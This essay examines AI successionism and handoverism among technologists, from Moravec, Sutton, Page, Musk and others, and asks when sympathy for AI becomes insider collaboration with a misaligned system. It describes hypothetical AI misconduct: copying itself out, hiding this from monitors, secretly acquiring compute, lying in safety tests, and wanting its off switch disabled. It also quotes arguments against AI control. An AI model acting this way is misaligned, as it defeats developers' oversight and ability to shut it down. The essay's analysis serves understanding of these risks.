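# AI successionism among technologists and the risk of collaboration with a misaligned AI

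## What do AI successionists believe, and what would siding with a misaligned AI involve?

AI successionism is the view that artificial intelligence should, or may rightly, replace humans as the ruling or only intelligent beings, even if this greatly harms humans. Some researchers, founders and writers around the technology industry have expressed this view, or something close to it, for about a decade. The practical worry is that successionists might help a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. For example, they might help such a system turn against the company that built it by copying itself to outside computers and hiding this from the staff who monitor it.

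An AI can be misaligned without being hostile. For example, a system that keeps a firm's accounts and secretly diverts money to buy itself more computing power is misaligned even if nobody is harmed. Some successionists do not regard misalignment as a fault. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel's definition, according to which successionists think it is wrong even to align AIs with human values, because AIs could become our moral superiors.

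Successionists often argue that favoring humans over AIs is a form of prejudice. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word *speciesism* in 1970 for giving animals' interests less weight merely because they are not human, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Technologists later applied the word to machines. According to Elon Musk, the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist for putting humans ahead of digital minds. The argument against speciesism does not automatically extend to AI, because Ryder and Singer based it on animals' capacity to suffer, and nobody has established whether any AI system can suffer.

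One can also accept the charge and still defend human control. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did roughly this in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. According to *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* in The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, he called his position "human chauvinism" and argued that humans' history of building society and civilisation justifies their continued control.

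### Prediction, permission, preference and duty

Someone who talks about AI replacing humanity may be making any of four claims: that AI will replace us, that this would be acceptable, that a world run or inhabited by AI would be better than a human one, or that there is a duty to bring that world about.

Predictions that AI will displace humans are easy to find, but making one doesn't imply wanting it to happen. *Remainder Humanism*, a newsletter item from Wisdom of Crowds, quotes several, including Elon Musk's remark that "Long-term, AI's gonna be in charge, to be totally frank, not humans." Musk found it hard to imagine humans staying in charge of something far more intelligent than all of them together. The item also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in 2017 that humans might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or might find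 a way to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's main software.) Altman was guessing at two possible futures, and he did not praise the one in which humans fade.

A person can expect AI to take control and still regret the prospect. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large companies. He expected an AI, with luck a benevolent one, to rule a permanently powerless humanity. He told her this was "not my preferred outcome", though he feared extinction more.

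Teslo also gives an example of permission. She has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took our place. People who say this have not asked for that outcome, and they may well prefer a different future.

Wanting humanity's reign to end goes further than predicting it, though people often express both together. The New York Review of Books quotes the critic Adam Kirsch on two seemingly opposed groups: people who see human extinction as the planet's only hope, and transhumanists, who believe that humans are destined to merge with machines. Kirsch thinks they share a conviction that the end of humanity's reign "is imminent, and that we should welcome it". Someone could believe the end is imminent and be horrified by it, so only the second half of that conviction expresses approval.

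The duty claim is the one least often stated plainly. David Shapiro (2026), who says he once held successionist beliefs, attributes it to Daniel Faggella in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. Faggella writes about what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI valuable enough that humans should willingly let it decide the future. Shapiro takes him to mean that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. This account is second-hand, and some readers take Faggella to be questioning whether humans must stay in charge, without assuming that AIs should take their place. Ginevra Davis, whose essay "The Silicon Man" Teslo quotes, writes more about humanity's purpose than its obligations. She holds that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that our displacement fulfills that purpose.

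The four claims depend on one another less than one might expect. Anyone who thinks succession is a duty must also think it permissible, but someone can prefer succession without thinking it a duty. An engineer may believe that a rival firm makes the better product and deserves to win the market, yet still be unwilling to leak her employer's designs to it. Similarly, someone may think an AI future better than a human one and still refuse to lie, steal or endanger anyone to bring it about. Whether successionist arguments can justify such acts is a separate question.

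Someone can predict that humans will lose control to AI and still fiercely oppose it. Ball wants people to avoid that outcome, and in *The Silent Consensus* he details how it might happen. OpenAI published the essay, which is adapted from his lecture, with a note that the views are the author's own. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than people can. Human involvement would then only slow the business down, so its managers and owners would have a strong incentive to hand over control, and competition would push other companies to do the same.

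Writers on AI successionism often combine the claim that AI should replace humanity with the claim that it inevitably will, sometimes for good reason. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, counts as successionist any ideology that frames replacement as some mixture of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". This broad definition suits his study of how such ideas spread and why people find them comforting, but it is much less useful for forecasting behaviour. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, reproduces a post of 16 November 2026 in which the venture capitalist Bill Gurley warned that many in the AI community believe humanity "should—or inevitably will" give control of the world to AI. Someone who believes only that the handover is inevitable has no reason of principle to help an AI bring it about. They might help in the hope of ending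 up on the winning side, but that is self-interest and requires no view about who deserves to inherit the Earth.

### Alexander's distinction: successionism and handoverism

The word "successionism" had only just reached a wide audience when Gurley wrote about it. In October 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander complained that critics of successionism were failing to separate it from *handoverism*, a milder position that he finds plausible. *Against Against Handover*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes "true successionism" as the belief that AIs should take over, killing humans or overriding their interests, and calls this very bad. Handoverism holds that humans should put their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well.

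Alexander argues that a state is a kind of service provider. If robots collected the rubbish more safely than people do, cities would let them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators or presidents differently. He then works through five proposals, from the weakest to the strongest.

In the weakest version of his proposal, Alexander would have military AIs value democracy itself, so that they answer to no individual or group. He argues that would-be tyrants fail today because they need workers to run the economy and troops to control the streets, and both groups believe in democratic rule. Once machines do both jobs, a president or small clique in command of the military AIs could seize power and keep it for good. In stronger versions, an AI stands for president, or each citizen has an AI delegate that votes as the citizen would with more knowledge and time. He titles the strongest version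 "God". Teslo, who thinks this is Alexander's favourite, quotes him as saying that people who had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned could ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

Some months earlier, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) had argued for something similar in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He wants humans to give AIs most high-stakes decisions once the systems are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested". These AIs would reflect on philosophy, and their values would shift as they did. This complicates Alexander's line. An AI might put human interests first on the day of the handover and change its mind after a few years of moral philosophy. By then, a person who had agreed to the handover for humanity's sake would have no say.

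Ball's objection applies to both sides of the distinction. He uses the term "silent consensus" for the expectation that human primacy will end, including in futures where the machines hold humans in high regard and everybody prospers. Teslo is also uneasy about the benign versions. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and where most of humanity would get the chance to consent.

These are serious objections to handover as a policy, but they are much weaker evidence that handoverists would side with an AI against its developers. A handoverist's support depends on the AI being aligned, and if an AI had deceived its developers and escaped their control, that would be very strong evidence that it was not. A consistent handoverist would then want it stopped. The risk is that handoverists could side with a misaligned AI by mistake, if it convinced them that it was trustworthy and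 the company was not.

### Torres's objection

Torres thinks the term "AI successionism" is too narrow, whereas Alexander complains that critics apply it to too many people. According to Torres, many influential figures reject the idea that AIs should displace us but still want "posthumans" to replace our biological species. Posthumans are people who have re-engineered their bodies, merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Torres compares an AI takeover to an invasive species released on an island, while in the posthuman version our own lineage changes into something else. Torres regards both as forms of "pro-extinctionism" and fears that if journalists write only about AI successors, readers will think there is no other kind.

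Torres cites Altman's view that humans must merge with machines to survive, and a passage in which Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, though with risks. Neither man says there that ordinary humans should die out, and Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say so publicly. Torres uses a further argument to connect such views to extinction. People who want posthumans may hold a "coexistence view", in which ordinary humans live on beside them, or a "replacement view", in which they do not. Torres thinks coexistence is wholly implausible because superior beings would have no use for us and would want our resources. That forecast may be right, but holding the coexistence view does not mean wanting anyone replaced.

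Below, *AI successionism* keeps its narrow sense of replacement by AI, and *handoverism* keeps Alexander's sense. The distinction matters for the question of collaboration because someone who hopes to upload his mind and live for a million years needs an AI that will do as he asks. As Torres describes them, people in this camp want an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) so that it will let them join it. A misaligned one threatens that plan, just as it threatens everybody else. Torres's point still holds for anyone counting the people who would accept the end of biological humanity, since counting only AI successionists would give too low a number.

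### Where collaboration begins

Believing in succession is one thing and helping a particular machine is another, with several stages in between.

| Conduct | Example | Collaboration? |
|---|---|---|
| Private approval | An engineer thinks AI should inherit the world and tells nobody | No |
| Public advocacy | A founder gives talks in favour of succession | No |
| Refusal to obstruct | An outside expert declines a company's request to help trace an escaped model | No |
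| Deliberate inaction on duty | A reviewer of security alerts sees a model copying itself out and closes the alert | Yes |
| Active help | An employee gives the model a password, or falsifies a safety test on its behalf | Yes |

*Collaboration* here means knowingly helping a misaligned AI against the people entitled to control it, whether by acting or by deliberately failing to act. It begins at the fourth row. The outside expert and the reviewer both leave the AI alone, perhaps out of the same sympathy, but the company relies on the reviewer and has probably built its other safeguards on the assumption that someone reads the alerts. Doing nothing counts as collaboration only when the person has a duty to act. In practice, the people with such a duty are mostly *insiders*, whose jobs give them access to an AI developer's models, training, safeguards or decisions.

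Some cases are hard to classify. An employee who resigns on principle is no longer responsible for reviewing alerts, but one who walks out during an incident so that nobody will answer them has deliberately failed to do the job. Advocacy is normally just speech, but telling a company's staff which controls to switch off while a model is escaping comes close to active help.

The word "entitled" also matters, because collaboration concerns a system whose goals its developers and users would reject, in a conflict with people who have a legitimate claim to control it. Suppose a president orders Alexander's military AIs to carry out a coup. If they refuse, they are doing what their designers intended, and an officer who backs them is not siding with a misaligned AI. Likewise, a company's staff might support a model that refuses a plainly unlawful order.

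An engineer who runs a program that a misaligned AI has disguised as routine maintenance has not collaborated with it, however much damage follows, because she didn't know she was helping it. Someone who knows that the AI is evading its developers, and believes its false story that they are mistreating it, is harder to judge. He does collaborate, since he knows whom he is helping and against whom, but he acts because of a lie. He need not be a successionist, since pity for the AI would be enough to motivate him.

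An employee who knowingly helps a misaligned AI for money, for example by copying out its weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), is also collaborating with it, and the harm is the same as if he had acted out of conviction. But his case is not evidence of successionism, because a bribe might have persuaded someone with no opinion about whether AI should succeed humanity. Attributing the act to belief would require some sign that he would have done it unpaid, which may be hard to find if the AI offered him both a payment and a cause.

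## What have prominent technologists said in their own words?

The technologists quoted below predict that machines will take over from humans or say that this would be acceptable, and a few clearly look forward to it. In these statements, none of them urges anyone to help an AI against its developers. Only Richard Sutton discusses at any length what should happen when AIs and the people who control them have different goals, and he recommends cooperation and new institutions.

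### Moravec's *Mind Children*

The picture of AI as humanity's offspring owes much to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he predicted that intelligent machines would work for us for a time and then, like grown children, go off to seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. He also described how a person might join them. A robot surgeon would scan the brain layer by layer and copy it into a computer, until the patient's mind ran on the machine and no longer needed the body. The book therefore described both futures that Torres objects to, one in which AIs replace us and one in which we become something like them.

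In a 1989 article, Moravec called himself "an author who cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century", and in the same sentence he went on to suggest how to help the process along. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, an essay that attacks such views, quotes the passage. Moravec expected AIs to take over their own design and construction, after which they would no longer depend on human society, and the obvious way for a roboticist to bring that day closer was to build better robots. He was encouraging research and didn't suggest that anyone deceive or betray the people in charge of it, though out of context the passage sounds like an offer to side with the machines.

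His comparison with parents and children leaves little room for consent, because children don't need their parents' permission to grow up, and parents who refuse it usually look foolish. That makes the comparison comforting, but it assumes that the machines will resemble our children in the ways that matter to us.

### Sutton before the Turing Award

Richard Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, has talked about succession for at least a decade. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. He and Andrew Barto received the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

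In his slides *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton estimated a chance of about 90% that human-level AI will eventually arrive, and a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2040. He used a chart by Moravec to show how fast computers were improving. The undated slides are on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. Sutton projected in them that a computer would become world champion at the board game Go in 2025, so he must have made them before 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

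The last part of Sutton's slides is about "sharing power", which he called the hard problem. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He argued that keeping AIs as slaves would be wrong and would also fail in the long run: "If we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries." He complained that many people in the room were trying to make slavery work. He wanted them to accept that some AIs would be outside human control, and to set up social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms so that humans and AIs could compete and cooperate without disaster. His first step was to "lose your sense of entitlement", and his second was to include AIs in one's circle of empathy.

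Humans survive in this picture, though Sutton thought that "conventional humans" would inevitably matter less. He proposed institutions and said nothing about escapes, but the comparison with slavery could lead someone else to help an AI escape, since most people now admire those who broke the law to help slaves do so. His definition of a slave as someone who works unwillingly also limits the comparison, because an AI that really wanted to do what its developers asked would not be a slave. Most alignment researchers are trying to make AIs of that kind.

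Sutton considered a much darker outcome in a 2015 talk, possibly the one that went with these slides. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills us all, then asked whether it would be "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". His question implies that this outcome would be permissible even though nobody had consented to it. But he described it as a case in which everything has failed, so he almost certainly wasn't recommending it.

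By 2023 Sutton was speaking more firmly. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at an academic event in Toronto that year that it may be desirable, and even necessary, for us to grant autonomy to advanced AI agents one day. That would leave the decision to us. But Jacobin quotes him as saying, in a talk on succession that July, that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Truthdig adds that he described the coming world as "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad".

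Sutton's statement that "we should not resist succession" has more bearing on collaboration than anything else he has said, because it is advice about how to behave. For most people, following it would mean only not campaigning against AI, but for an insider who reviews security alerts, it could mean letting one pass, which would be collaboration. Sutton was talking about the long-run course of history, though, and the quoted passages don't concern an AI escaping from a company. An insider who used his words as an excuse would first have to decide that the system in front of her was humanity's successor and not a faulty product, and Sutton gave no test for telling the two apart.

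"Biological extinction, that's not the point," Sutton told Garrison Lovely, who wrote the Jacobin article, because our understanding and intelligence "can go on without meat humans". He also included consciousness in what he hopes will last, but he qualified it with "if you will", so it's unclear how much he would insist on it. If consciousness has to survive, an AI that killed everybody and felt nothing would be a catastrophe even by Sutton's standards, whereas almost any AI able to take over the world would meet them if intelligence is enough.

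### Sutton since the Turing Award

Sutton won the prize in March 2025, and it brought him a larger audience. Soon afterwards he told the Canadian technology site BetaKit that people who predict an AI catastrophe are "out of line". That May he gave the closing keynote at Upper Bound, a conference in Edmonton. On its page for the recording, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), the host institute, Amii, describes the talk as his first large-scale public presentation since the award.

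BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* covers the political part of the speech. Sutton compared efforts to control AI with efforts to control people through speech restrictions, tariffs and sanctions, and said that fear drives both. His examples of "centralized control" included open letters calling for a pause, proposals to limit computing power and attempts to align AIs with people's goals. He preferred "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, though he admitted that humans often "suck" at cooperating. He also said that part of humanity's role in the universe is to create intelligent machines that will go on to design new things. *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton at the University of California, Los Angeles, likewise calls AI the "inevitable next big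 step in the development of the universe".

Sutton dislikes alignment and thinks different goals are normal and healthy, so he would not be alarmed merely because an AI was misaligned. But his view requires cooperation, and an AI that lies to its developers or secretly copies itself to outside computers is not cooperating with them. Someone who took decentralized cooperation seriously would have grounds to oppose such an AI, and might have to oppose a domineering company as well.

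In September 2025 Sutton gave a keynote at a technology conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that some organizations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it. He also gave a four-part argument for expecting power to pass to AI, which Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) summarises. He made the same argument more fully that year in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and the transcript is the best record of his views.

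Sutton argues that no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and that people do not agree about how the world should be run. He says researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, then go beyond human-level intelligence to build superintelligence. Over time, he argues, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power. He concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He had already alluded to the second possibility in a 2022 keynote in Alberta when, according to Amii, he spoke of understanding intelligence well enough to create "(or become)" beings of greater intelligence.

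The last step is the most doubtful. In his slides, Sutton used the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence, the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. On that definition, very intelligent machines would be good at gaining power if they wanted it. Whether they would want it depends on their goals, which the four steps don't settle. A superintelligent AI whose main goal was to follow the instructions of an elected government might leave that government in charge, however easily it could take over. Sutton could reply that, without any worldwide agreement, somebody will build an AI that does want power. That is a serious reply, but it depends on such an AI being able to beat all the others.

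The argument yields only a prediction, and Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. He still encouraged people to feel good about it. In his account, the universe began with dust, which formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Living things, he says, copy themselves without understanding how they work; parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it deliberately and much faster. Sutton thinks we "should be proud" of starting this transition. It seems to him that we can choose whether to treat AIs as offspring whose achievements we celebrate or as strangers who ought to horrify us.

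Patel objected that the Nazis were human too, and that if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would worry about handing them power despite our kinship with them. Sutton answered that most people have never had much say over who runs their country or controls the atom bombs. How someone feels about succession depends partly on how good they think the present is, and he thinks it is "pretty bad". This explains why Sutton is willing to take the risk, but it doesn't answer Patel, because a bad situation can get worse. As Patel's next example showed, a Russian in the 1900s might have been desperate to be rid of the tsar and still have wanted to know what kind of change the revolutionaries had in mind.

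Near the end of the interview, Patel suggested bringing up AIs as we bring up children, with honesty and decent values but without a detailed plan for their lives. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach. He instead set out his clearest condition, that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. Anyone who accepts this condition has a strong reason not to help an AI seize power, because a takeover would impose an enormous change on everyone.

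The condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because none of the four steps depends on anybody's consent. If the steps are right, succession will come even if most people oppose it, and at best people might have some say over how it happens. Sutton did not tell Patel what should be done if they refuse. He also gave no timetable, though the phrase "over time" in his last step suggests a gradual shift more than a sudden takeover.

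Later in 2025 Sutton spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* repeats the main quotations. Sutton asked whether the parents of a child would want a button to turn the child off if it did the wrong thing, and complained that people simply assume we should be able to control AIs. He also said that "If it was really true that we were holding the universe back", then "I think it would be OK", where the second "it" seems from the context to mean our being surpassed or dying out. He accepts that outcome on a demanding condition, and the headline overstates this by calling it a secret hope. The remark about the button bears more directly on collaboration, because an off switch is one of the main things a misaligned AI would want somebody to disable. Sutton questions whether developers should have one, but he does not suggest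 that an employee who agrees with him should disable her company's.

Sutton's statements in 2026 are milder. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), on his lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports a technical talk with no mention of succession. He described an AI design called OaK, in which an agent keeps learning while in use and sets many of its own sub-problems. In a Sequoia Capital podcast that year, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he discussed Oak Lab, the company he and Javed founded to build such agents. When co-host Alfred Lin asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right, Sutton said, "I don't think that's true at all," and predicted that the world would become more exciting and interesting for humans.

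Sutton may have chosen his words for his audience, since he mentioned talking to his hosts about investing that day. Still, he was not contradicting his old slides, which described humans as becoming less important rather than irrelevant. He also now has his own company, so he might be among the developers a misaligned AI turned on.

### Schmidhuber and Davis

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who works in Switzerland, tells a similar story about the universe. Truthdig quotes him, without giving a date or occasion, as saying that in the long run "humans will not remain the crown of creation". He finds this "okay", because there is beauty and greatness in knowing that one is a tiny part of a larger scheme that takes the universe from lower to higher complexity. Humans could lose that status and still survive for a very long time, and in the quoted passage Schmidhuber neither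 asks for their consent nor calls on them to do anything.

Such stories appeal partly because they give humans a respectable place in events they can't control. They are much less useful as guides to action. Complexity may increase with or without any particular AI, and Schmidhuber's remark wouldn't help an employee decide whether to report a model that had lied in a safety test.

Ginevra Davis is an essayist, not an AI researcher, but her essay "The Silicon Man", in the magazine Arena, puts the idea more bluntly than the scientists do. Teslo quotes her as writing that humans "exist as an intermediary step. A bootloader, if you will." Teslo calls the essay the best account of the impulse to welcome our demise. He takes Davis to be proposing the idea herself, and to be including humanity's extinction as well as its loss of power.

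If Teslo is right, Davis goes beyond saying that we may create our successors and presents doing so as the purpose of humans. That doesn't make it a duty without a further argument that people ought to do whatever they evolved to do, which hardly anyone believes about the rest of life. Human teeth evolved partly for eating meat, for example, but that doesn't oblige vegetarians to eat it. If creating successors is a matter of evolutionary purpose, consent is also irrelevant, because evolution doesn't depend on consent. In the lines Teslo quotes, Davis sets no conditions on what the successor must be like.

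### Musk and the biological bootloader

As early as August 2014, when Elon Musk was one of the best-known people warning about AI, he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence, but that this unfortunately looked increasingly probable. According to Teslo, he first became interested in AI as a way to fight Larry Page's successionism. Truthdig reports that as late as the end of 2023, Musk posted that "the real battle is between the extinctionists and the humanists" and counted himself among the humanists.

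Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* quotes an April 2025 post in which Musk wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". He introduced this as something he had mentioned several years before, and the forecast had hardly changed since 2014, but he no longer expressed regret about it. Oligarch Watch, which is very critical of Musk, goes further than the post does when it claims he all but said that the point of humanity is to create the AI that will supplant it. Musk wrote only about what appears to be happening, and people often leave their feelings out of a one-line prediction.

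Teslo quotes a remark that is better evidence that Musk has changed his mind. Musk said it would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" if superintelligence went on to reach other stars. Calling an outcome a success means approving of it, so he was stating a preference, even if he was half-joking. Teslo says Musk seems to have made his peace with the possibility that something better will replace us, and her caution seems right.

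He doesn't appear to want humans gone. In 2024 he predicted that biological intelligence would eventually make up less than 1% of the total, but said that it could still serve as a "backstop" if the machines failed. He worried that AI might be brittle, because silicon circuit boards do badly out in the elements. This argument for keeping humans rests on their usefulness in preserving intelligence in general, so it would no longer apply once AIs could repair themselves in any conditions.

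Musk doesn't ask in any of these remarks whether people would agree to such a future, and none of the remarks is about an AI in revolt. He owns an AI company, and its Grok models could escape his control as easily as other developers' models could escape theirs. Someone can be content for superintelligence to inherit the galaxy eventually and still be furious if a current model leaks his company's secrets.

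The table sorts the statements into the four kinds of claim.

| Speaker | Date and setting | Kind of claim | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 book, 1989 article | Prediction, preference | None quoted |
| Sutton | 2015 talk | Permission | None; he was discussing a case where "everything fails" |
| Sutton | July 2023 talk | Prediction, permission, advice not to resist | None quoted |
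| Sutton | 2025 interview with Patel | Prediction, preference | Change should be voluntary |
| Sutton | 2025 interview with the Wall Street Journal | Permission | Humans really are holding the universe back |
| Sutton | 2026 podcast | Prediction that humans will stay relevant | His research succeeds |
| Schmidhuber | Undated remark | Prediction, permission | None quoted |
| Davis | Undated essay | Preference, expressed as humanity's purpose | None quoted |
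| Musk | 2014 post | Prediction, with regret | None |
| Musk | April 2025 post | Prediction | None |
| Musk | "Success condition" remark, by November 2026 | Preference | Superintelligence spreads to the stars |

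## Which remarks are doubtful, ironic or misreported?

Three of the best-known remarks about AI and the end of humanity are harder to interpret than Sutton's. Other people reported Larry Page's remark. He almost certainly did call Elon Musk a speciesist, but only Musk claims that Page was content for humans to die out. Guillaume Verdon wrote under a pen name, and his early writing was probably sincere in substance and exaggerated in tone. Many people know Peter Thiel's remark only from a short clip. Thiel said that the human race should survive, and he seems to want humans transformed, not replaced by AI.

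### Larry Page and Elon Musk

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) gives an eyewitness account of the quarrel in *Life 3.0*. He dates it to 18 July 2015, at a party that Musk and his then wife gave in California's Napa Valley. After cocktails, Page and Musk began to argue about the future of AI and continued into the small hours, while a growing circle of guests listened and joined in.

According to Tegmark, Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page said the outcome was "almost certain to be good" if people let digital minds be free and did not try to stop or enslave them. He thought life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He worried mainly that paranoia about AI would delay this future, or that the military would take over AI. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy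 everything people care about. At times Page called him "specieist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior.

Tegmark's account is the best available evidence. He published it within about two years of the exchange, before Musk fell out with OpenAI, and he writes about Page with obvious affection. But he paraphrases Page's argument, quoting only the insult, and "digital utopianism" is his own name for Page's position. He was also not a neutral observer, since he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Musk had given it $10 million that January.

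*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), describes the same party. The reporters spoke to more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, including two of the guests. They say the two men talked by a fire pit beside the pool, and that some of the more than 30 guests gathered round to hear Page, who has a vocal cord condition and spoke in a whisper. In this version, Page predicted that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed. The article doesn't name the two guests it interviewed. One of them may have been Tegmark, in which case the two accounts are less independent than they look.

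In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson (2023) reports that Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, or even in consciousness. Page argued that machine consciousness, if possible, would be just as valuable as ours, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. At least part of this account came from Musk, who explained the disagreement to Isaacson, according to Fortune (2023).

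These accounts agree that Page welcomed digital life and thought Musk prejudiced against it, but what he expected to happen to humans is much less clear. Merging with machines is not the same as losing to them, so Page may have expected some humans to be among the winners. His view of consciousness is as unclear as Sutton's. In Isaacson's account, Page values machines because they might be conscious, but Tegmark recalls him arguing over dinner that whether machines would necessarily be conscious was a red herring.

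#### When did it happen?

Isaacson dates the quarrel to Musk's birthday party in 2013. Metz and colleagues place it at his 44th birthday party. Musk was born in June 1971, so that must have been in 2015, the year Tegmark gives. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal essay for which Sutton was interviewed, gives 2017. This is almost certainly a slip, because 2017 is the year Tegmark's book came out.

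Musk has given both of the other dates for the exchange. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*, which describes his legal complaint against OpenAI, puts it before Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind, announced in January 2014. But Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk told the court it took place in 2015.

The date matters because a quarrel in 2013 would help explain why Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, while one in July 2015 would help explain the founding of OpenAI a few months later. The argument that Tegmark watched surely took place in 2015. But Isaacson says that Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively during late-night conversations at Page's house, so Page may well have made similar remarks in 2013. Somebody may since have merged two arguments into one.

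#### What Musk added under oath

Musk gave the most damning version in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk called this insane, and Page then called him a speciesist.

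If Page said that, he was an AI successionist in the full sense. But only Musk has reported the line. It does not appear in Tegmark's account or in the one by Metz and colleagues, though a listener would not easily forget it. In Tegmark's version, Page was confident that things would turn out well, which doesn't imply that he would accept a bad outcome. Page may have said both things, perhaps because Musk pressed him to suppose the worst.

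Musk once described Page more kindly. According to getAbstract's summary of a 2017 Vanity Fair article by Maureen Dowd, Musk feared that well-intentioned people such as his friend Page might develop destructive AI by accident. That would be an odd description of someone who had told him that human extinction would be acceptable. Musk may have been tactful in 2017, or he may have come to remember Page's remarks more harshly as the friendship faded.

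Musk also stood to gain a great deal from the story. He told the court that "the reason OpenAI exists" is that Page called him a speciesist. Musk was accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its founding purpose and, according to Roytburg, seeking more than $150 billion in damages, so it helped his case to say that he had founded it to protect humanity. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that he had never before told the story under oath, and that everything he said served his lawsuit.

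OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's safety fears seemed to grow whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Savitt repeatedly challenged Musk's testimony as inconsistent with an earlier deposition. Savitt also asked whether anyone but Musk had claimed that his 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. The Page story is better corroborated, because Tegmark published the insult years before the lawsuit. Nobody has offered similar support for the remark about extinction.

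The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't help establish what Page said at a party, because the jurors did not have to decide that. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that they took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted their finding and dismissed his claims.

Musk has also given differing accounts of how the friendship ended. Observer reports that he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that the insult was "the last straw". At the trial, he testified that Page refused to speak to him again after he recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI scientists, for OpenAI. Fortune also calls the hiring the real cause of the break. Both accounts could be true if Musk lost patience over the insult and Page over the hiring, but then the dispute was partly about staff and not only about humanity.

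#### What Page has said

Page did not answer the Wall Street Journal's request for comment for its essay, and *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* says he has not commented on Musk's story. His silence is only weak evidence that the story is true, because he seldom speaks to journalists and a denial would have drawn more attention to it.

One public remark by Page suggests that he does care whether humanity survives. According to Fortune, in 2014 he praised Musk for wanting to go to Mars "to back up humanity" and called that a worthy goal. He may just have been generous about a friend's project, but people who are indifferent to humanity's survival don't usually praise plans to protect it.

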